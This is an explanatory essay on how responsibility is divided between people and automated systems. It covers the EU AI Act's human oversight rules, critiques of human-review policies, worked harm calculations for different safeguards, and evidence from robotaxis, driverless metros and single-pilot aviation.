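Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be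 able to do five things:

| What overseers must be able to do | Example: software that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter knows that it reads unusual career paths poorly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may trust a high score too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of success |
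| Ignore, override or reverse the output | She can interview somebody whom it ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can halt it before it sends out rejections |

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An unofficial commentary, *EU AI Act human oversight*, argues that, of the three, overseers most often lack authority. If a manager reviews every override as an exception, the overseer does not really have the power to overrule the system.

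Article 14 places most of the duties on the organisations that control the design and the working conditions. They also face the fines for breaching these duties, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (less for small companies). But IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the person in charge followed the provider's instructions will matter. A provider could therefore protect itself by writing a long list of instructions that no overseer can follow in practice, which would create a moral crumple zone.

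The article also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Its duty on automation bias is particularly weak because it requires only that people can remain aware of the bias. Doctors trained to check AI output critically still followed errors planted in it.

#### The two-person check

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cameras scan 50,000 people at a stadium, correctly flag nine who are on the list and wrongly flag 50 who are not. Each checker confirms 90% of the correct matches and 20% of the wrong ones:

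| Check | Correct matches confirmed | Wrong matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 8.1 | 10 |
| Two people, who must both confirm | 7.3 | 2 |

If the two checkers make independent mistakes, the second prevents eight wrongful stops and loses less than one correct match on average. But a recital to the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so their judgements may not be very independent.

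The rule also has a large exemption for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A second check might take too long when police are looking for a kidnapped child. But a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption can remove the check where people most need it.

#### Dates, guidance and standards

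Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

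According to the law's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The Omnibus also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so companies now have to take measures to support that understanding. Deployers must still train the people they assign to oversight.

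Standards matter because Article 14 is general. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they translate legal requirements into technical specifications that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so it seems unlikely to set limits for particular uses, such as how many tumours a radiologist may miss because of her software.

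The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidelines on risk management and quality management as still to come. In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

Much of the automation with the longest history of accidents falls outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules, and the Act does not cover military systems. The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime, though the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules.

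### Three other ways to divide responsibility

Lawmakers and officials have divided responsibility differently for cars and weapons:

| Rules | Who carries the main duty | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company that answers for the car's driving | Take over after a request |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | The manufacturer, which must show that the car is safe | Whatever role the design gives them |
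| US directive on autonomy in weapons | Commanders, operators and the officials who approve the weapon | Exercise judgement over the use of force |

The British Act comes closest to making whoever controls the car responsible for it. While an approved car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way it drives, but is still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over, this immunity ends when the time allowed runs out, so too short a period would make the user a moral crumple zone again. An injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold certain safety information from the authorities. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government didn't plan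 to bring the full scheme into effect until the second half of 2027.

UN vehicle regulations determine which cars manufacturers may sell, and leave liability to national law. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems. The driver remains responsible, but the car must monitor whether he is engaged and warn him if he isn't. A draft regulation would cover automated driving well beyond the motorway-type roads of Regulation 157, whether or not a person is there to take over. The manufacturer would have to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), pass an audit of how it manages safety, and report problems after the car is on sale. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote that June. New regulations usually take at least six months to come into force, so this one would probably not apply before 2027.

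The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment in advance by deciding where to use a weapon and against what, without anyone having to approve each shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow something similar. The directive also requires realistic testing and training, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

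One exception to that review covers human-supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle manually. A Patriot battery would probably qualify, even though the 2003 shootdowns involved Patriots. The directive is also internal policy, which the department can change or waive much more easily than Congress can change a law.

### Green's objection

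Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and some demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably.

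He thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can add an official who signs off each decision, and then present the system as safe. If a decision turns out badly, the agency and the software company can blame the official. A ban on solely automated decisions is especially easy to evade. EDPS cites police in Durham, England, who used software to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the prediction. EDPS recommends that organisations treat such a system as if it were autonomous.

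Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval. If people can't provide the oversight that would make an algorithm acceptable, the agency shouldn't use it.

A large agency could gather this evidence by running the algorithm on past cases, or alongside existing staff without acting on its output. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the agency would need about 92 errors to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. With an algorithm that errs in 1% of cases, reviewers would have to check about 9,200 cases, or far fewer if the agency planted errors. A small town with a few hundred cases a year would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, which may not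 apply to its own staff.

### Replies to Green

Green's pessimism about reviewers is only partly right, because how well people and AI perform together depends on the task. This is a reason to test each arrangement, as Green proposes, rather than assume that none will work. An agency should also test its existing procedure. If unaided officials make more mistakes than the algorithm and its reviewers together, waiting for better evidence also harms people.

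Another reply is that overseers can be useful without catching many errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, 2023) lists several other purposes, such as slowing a process down, explaining a decision and treating the person affected with dignity. Someone who has lost a benefit, for example, may reasonably want to put their case to a person. But this defence works only if lawmakers specify the purpose, because an official needs time and good manners to listen to people, but needs evidence and the power to overrule the algorithm to correct it.

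Johann Laux accepts much of the criticism and tries to design institutions around it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so a good system should not depend on trusting them. He distinguishes people who can change a particular decision from those who check the overseers' work. He then borrows six principles from democratic government:

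- Overseers have to give reasons for their decisions.
- Their mandates expire and need renewal.
- They decide in groups where possible.
- No single institution has unlimited powers.
- People can challenge decisions in court and hold the overseers to account.
- The process is open to outside scrutiny.

Some of these principles address problems that training cannot. For example, a mandate that expires makes an agency reconsider whether its reviewers are still useful after the software has improved. However, nobody has shown that Laux's proposed design reduces errors. Members of a group can share a bias, and courts usually act after the harm. The design is also too slow and expensive for a programmer approving an agent's commands, though a company could use parts of it to check how its approval system performs overall.

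Institutional oversight can also be as ineffective as individual oversight. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, it was asked for confidentiality agreements. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades only after public protests, days after students had received them.

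## Comparing the strategies, with and without a human

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Agencies also have to compare human oversight with the alternatives, because the money spent on a reviewer could instead pay for a stricter limit or an automatic check.

| Strategy | Time needed to act | Hazards covered | Hazards added | Usefulness lost | Can it fail across a fleet at once? |
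|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | None, if set in advance | Conditions that designers foresaw | People may turn to something riskier | Every task outside the limits | Yes, if the limit is wrong |
| Automatic protection | Milliseconds to seconds | The few dangers its sensors and rules cover | Sudden false activations | Little, unless it misfires often | Yes, if every copy has the same flaw |
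| Automatic stop or backup | Seconds to minutes | Faults and doubts that the system detects | Stopping in a dangerous place | The rest of the task | Yes, if one event stops them all |
| Monitor | A second or two if alert, much longer if not | Visible mistakes, including unforeseen ones | False interventions | Little, but wages are high | Rarely, since people's attention lapses at different times |
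| Fallback | Seconds in a car, up to half an hour in a nuclear plant | Limits that the system recognises | Hasty or unskilled control | The person must stay available | Rarely, if each machine has its own person |
| Remote assistant | Seconds, or minutes in a queue | Scenes that the machine asks about | Wrong answers | Short waits | Yes, if many machines ask together |
| Reviewer | Seconds to days | Errors visible in the output | Correct decisions overturned | Delay, if approval comes first | Partly, since reviewers share instructions |

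The average harm can understate the risk of a whole fleet failing at once. Suppose a storm gives each of 1,000 robotaxis a 1% chance of stalling. If the cars fail independently, about ten stall, and the city copes. If they share a flaw that appears in one storm in a hundred, the average is still ten, but in that one storm all 1,000 cars stall and block the ambulances. Human drivers make many mistakes, but seldom all at the same moment. But a company can repair a shared flaw everywhere with one update, while it would have to retrain drivers one by one.

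### One thousand hard situations

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system meets 1,000 hard situations and mishandles 20 of them, doing harm each time unless something intervenes. The company can choose between these safeguards:

- A supervisor catches half of the failures, but harmfully overrides 0.5% of the correct actions.
- Automatic protection catches 80% of the failures, but harmfully misfires in 0.1% of the other situations.
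- The system stops when it is unsure. It stops in 15 of the 20 situations it would have mishandled and in 100 others, and 2% of the stops do harm.

The review formula gives the harm that remains in each case:

| Arrangement | Failures not caught | Harm from intervening | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Supervisor | 10 | 4.9 | 14.9 |
| Automatic protection | 4 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
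| Protection and supervisor | 2 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Stopping when unsure | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 |

The supervisor makes the unprotected system safer but the protected one more dangerous. Protection leaves only four failures to catch, and she catches two. But she has as many chances to do harm as she did without protection, in the 980 situations that the system handles correctly. Even if she caught all four failures, the total would be 5.9, which is worse than protection alone.

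The ranking depends on the assumptions. Changing one at a time gives these results:

| Changed assumption | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| The supervisor harmfully overrides fewer than 0.2% of correct actions | Adding her to the protection reduces harm |
| The system mishandles more than 48 situations | The same |
| Protection catches less than 51% of the failures | The same |
| A missed failure does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a bad override | The same |
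| Protection catches less than 30% of the failures | The supervisor alone does better than protection alone |
| The system stops for 18 of its 20 failures | Stopping becomes the best choice, with 4.4 harms |
| More than 8.6% of stops do harm | Stopping becomes worse than the supervisor alone |

The supervisor's rate of harmful overrides matters most here. An estimate of 0.5% may be too high for a driver on an empty road, where needless braking usually hurts nobody, and too low for a crew with seconds to decide whether to fire a missile. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is as likely to catch a failure that the protection misses as any other failure. If the same things confuse both her and the protection (a common-cause failure), she adds even less.

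Stopping when unsure leaves fewer harms than relying on the supervisor, but the system stops in more than one hard situation in nine. A remote assistant could get most of the stopped machines moving again. If the assistant wrongly releases 10% of the 15 that were right to stop, total harms rise by 1.5 to 8.8. The assistant would then make the system more useful but slightly less safe. The company might still prefer this arrangement, because customers would soon go back to driving themselves if a robotaxi stopped so often.

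A company would struggle to find the better arrangement by trying both. It would need about 6,000 hard situations under each to have just a 50% chance of detecting the difference between 5.0 and 7.9 harms per thousand at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Waymo's crash rates

Robotaxis provide the largest real comparison between a machine and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes their crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places:

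| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The last row represents about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. A robotaxi has less control over whether it is hit from behind than over whether it hits the car in front.

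Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and mileage data for ordinary passenger vehicles, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this last correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%.

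#### Checks by insurers

IIHS, the insurers' research institute, did its own analysis, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes qualified, and 89 of those involved Waymo.

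Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage, and its researchers had to judge which crashes to count. But IIHS had no robotaxi business to promote, and its researchers reached a similar result for injuries.

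The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims, which avoid some of the problems with police reports. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have, according to The Daily Perspective's *Waymo's Safety Record Marks a Turning Point for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 90% and 86%. The exact percentage for injuries is uncertain because Waymo's cars led to only two injury claims, but human drivers would have led to about 26.

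Judging by the comparison with recent models, automatic emergency braking alone is unlikely to explain Waymo's reduction in pedestrian injury crashes. In the PARTS study, emergency braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by only 9%, while Waymo reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics say that Waymo mostly demonstrates the value of emergency braking, because it compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Newer equipment probably does account for part of Waymo's advantage.

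#### What the rates leave out

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) points out that the cars often run empty between rides. This lowers Waymo's injury rate because an empty car has nobody inside to injure, but airbag deployments depend much less on how many people are on board, and they fell by the same 82%. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if its cars drive more at night than ordinary cars do, the comparison understates their safety.

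Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report deaths separately. By the 3/n rule, 271 million miles would barely be enough to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, even if there had been no deaths. The rates do not cover freeways, where Waymo had problems in 2026. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Koopman argues that combined figures like these can serve as public relations and play down rare cases and traffic jams.

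The rates are fairly strong evidence that Waymo's whole system causes fewer injuries on city streets than the local drivers it might replace. They don't show whether having a person in the car would make it safer. Waymo's system also includes remote assistants, and nobody has published what the crash rate would be without them. IIHS found that 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes happened while a person was supervising the car, but federal rules don't require companies to report how many miles they drive with a supervisor. So the federal data can't show whether supervised cars crashed more or less often than unsupervised ones.

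### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without monitors

Tesla has run robotaxis both with and without an employee on board. It started the service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors, and reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but not steer it.

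*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that the Tesla cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers. In an earlier comparison, Electrek put the human rate at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash per 200,000 miles with unreported crashes included. Using only police-reported crashes for human drivers would make Tesla's crash rate look about nine times the human rate.

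The first figure seems to count crashes rather than vehicles. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so an average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. Tesla also has to report minor bumps that most drivers would not. If only 22% of its crashes were serious enough for a driver to report, as in the IIHS study, about three of the fourteen would count, or one per 260,000 miles, which is close to the human rate. The true share may be higher, because the government relaxed the reporting rule for minor incidents in 2025. If half of the crashes counted, Tesla's rate would be about two and a half times the human one, but fourteen crashes are too few to establish how the two rates compare.

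Tesla later removed the monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Between 22 January and 18 October 2026, its cars drove 3.1 million miles with no employee on board. Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments, and estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. But Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that the injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out a case in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. The comparison is fair only if the human estimate excludes such crashes too.

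The driverless cars also had an easier job. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) says that Tesla keeps them to slow streets and car parks, and that the median speed before the 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal file was 1 mph. The blogger Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from the latest federal reports that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles driven and that remote operators had to intervene five times.

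Tesla's figures do not show that monitors cause crashes. Companies use monitors when they trust the software least, just as hospitals send the sickest patients to intensive care, where death rates are higher. Tesla's software, vehicles and cities also changed along with the staffing. The monitors may also have prevented crashes, which would not appear in any report.

A fair test would randomly assign monitors to cars running the same software on the same streets, but it would take a lot of driving. Suppose the cars crashed as rarely as Waymo's did in the IIHS study, and monitors prevented a quarter of the crashes. To have a 50% chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about 84 million miles with monitors and another 84 million without. At 25 mph, the monitors would work about 3.4 million hours. The company could learn more from far less driving by staging failures on a test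 track.

### Driverless metros

Metros have run without drivers for much longer than cars have. Lille in France opened a driverless line in 1983, and by 2018 UITP, the international public transport association, counted more than 1,000 km of fully automated metro lines worldwide. A signalling system keeps the trains apart, the track is closed to other traffic, and many stations have platform doors that open only when a train is in place. Staff in a control room watch the line, and others travel around it to deal with breakdowns and help passengers.

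Some serious accidents have happened on these lines. In 1993 a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. An attentive driver might have braked in time. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an automatic train carrying 213 passengers collided head-on with an empty train, injuring more than 200 people. The empty train's automation had failed safely after a fault, and a driver was recovering the train manually. Malaysia's transport minister attributed the crash mainly to this driver, who had taken the train in the wrong direction.

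Having a driver on an automatic train doesn't guarantee that a crash will be prevented either. In Washington in 2009, the equipment that detects trains on the track failed to detect a stationary one, and the automatic controls drove another train into it. The moving train's operator could see the track without relying on the faulty equipment, but she had only a few seconds to react and braked too late. She and eight passengers died.

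These cases can't show which arrangement is safer overall. Modern metros have so few fatal collisions that differences in the rate could easily be due to chance. Driverless lines also tend to be newer and are more likely to have platform doors. Even a before-and-after study of one line has this problem. Paris converted its oldest metro line to driverless trains by the end of 2012 and installed platform doors in the same project, so any fall in deaths on the track could be due to the doors. The long record of these lines does show that a railway can run safely without a driver when engineers control the surroundings and stopping is nearly always safe.

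### Flying with fewer pilots

An airliner has neither advantage, but manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations, in which one pilot flies the whole way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study, published in 2025, concluded that with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot during the cruise is as safe as flying with two.

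The second pilot does several jobs that designers would have to cover some other way. Each pilot checks the other's actions, and one can take over if the other becomes ill or drowsy. If one pilot rests while the other flies alone, the one flying could fall asleep without anyone noticing, and has to leave the controls to use the toilet. Waking the resting pilot takes time, and people think poorly for some minutes after deep sleep. On Air France flight 447, the captain had left two pilots in charge, but the aircraft had already stalled by the time he returned to the flight deck, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected.

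The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that between 2010 and 2014 a pilot became incapacitated on about one large airline flight in 34,000. At that rate, 30 million flights a year would include nearly 900 such cases. Most are stomach upsets, and the other pilot lands the aircraft. With only one pilot on board, each would be an emergency unless a machine could detect the problem and land the aircraft. Garmin's Autoland does this in small aircraft, but an airliner would need a much more reliable version.

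A lone pilot can also be the danger. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A second person would not always stop such an act, but regularly leaving one pilot alone creates more opportunities for it.

The EASA study compares two pilots with one, so it provides little evidence about whether a fully automatic airliner could be safe. It assesses hazards rather than comparing accident rates, because airlines don't fly large passenger aircraft with a single pilot. Small aircraft with a single pilot crash more often than airliners, but they also have simpler equipment, use worse airfields and often have less experienced pilots. The study found that equal safety couldn't be demonstrated, not that one pilot is more dangerous. That is still a good reason for a regulator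 to refuse to allow single-pilot airliners, since two-pilot airliners already have very few fatal accidents and the main benefit of the change would be lower costs.

### What decides the choice

These cases differ in how much time there is to act, whether a person can detect the error, whether anyone can undo it, and how often the machine needs help:

| Case | Time available | Can a person detect the error? | Can anyone undo it? | How often is help needed? | Main safeguard |
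|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program sends faulty orders | Under a second | Not in time | Only at a loss | Very rarely | Automatic limit on each order |
| Metro train loses its signal | Seconds, but it can stop | Usually not before the equipment does | Not after a collision | Rarely | Automatic stop, then trained staff |
| Robotaxi meets odd roadworks | Minutes, once it has stopped | Often | Yes, until the car moves | Often across a fleet | Remote assistant |
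| Airliner loses its speed readings | Minutes | Yes, with practice | Sometimes, at high altitude | Very rarely | Two trained pilots |
| AI agent wants to delete files | As long as necessary | The user knows what she meant | Only with a backup | A few times a session | Approval for that step |

A human safeguard fails, however skilled the person is, if the harm will happen before they can understand the problem. Designers can sometimes create more time, for example by making a car slow down before it signals for help.

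When there is enough time for a person to act, she is most useful if she knows something the machine doesn't. A user knows what she asked an agent to do, and metro staff on a platform can smell smoke. Someone with only the same information as the machine has to interpret it better to add anything, and an organisation can test whether she does by planting errors for her to catch.

The choice between auditing actions afterward and having a person approve them first depends partly on whether errors can be undone. Making actions reversible, perhaps by holding large payments for an hour, can let a person check them later instead of approving them in advance.

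How often a system needs help determines where the person should be. By the staffing calculation, if each call takes 30 seconds, one assistant could serve at most 20 cars that need help every ten minutes, but up to 1,200 that need it once every ten hours.

When a car rarely needs help, a person sitting in it spends hours with nothing to do and gets little practice. An assistant who serves 500 such cars gets 50 calls an hour, enough to stay alert and skilled. This works only if the car recognises that it needs help and can wait safely for the answer. If it can't do both, the company has to improve the automatic safeguards, narrow the operating domain, or keep a person on board and accept that she will miss some failures.
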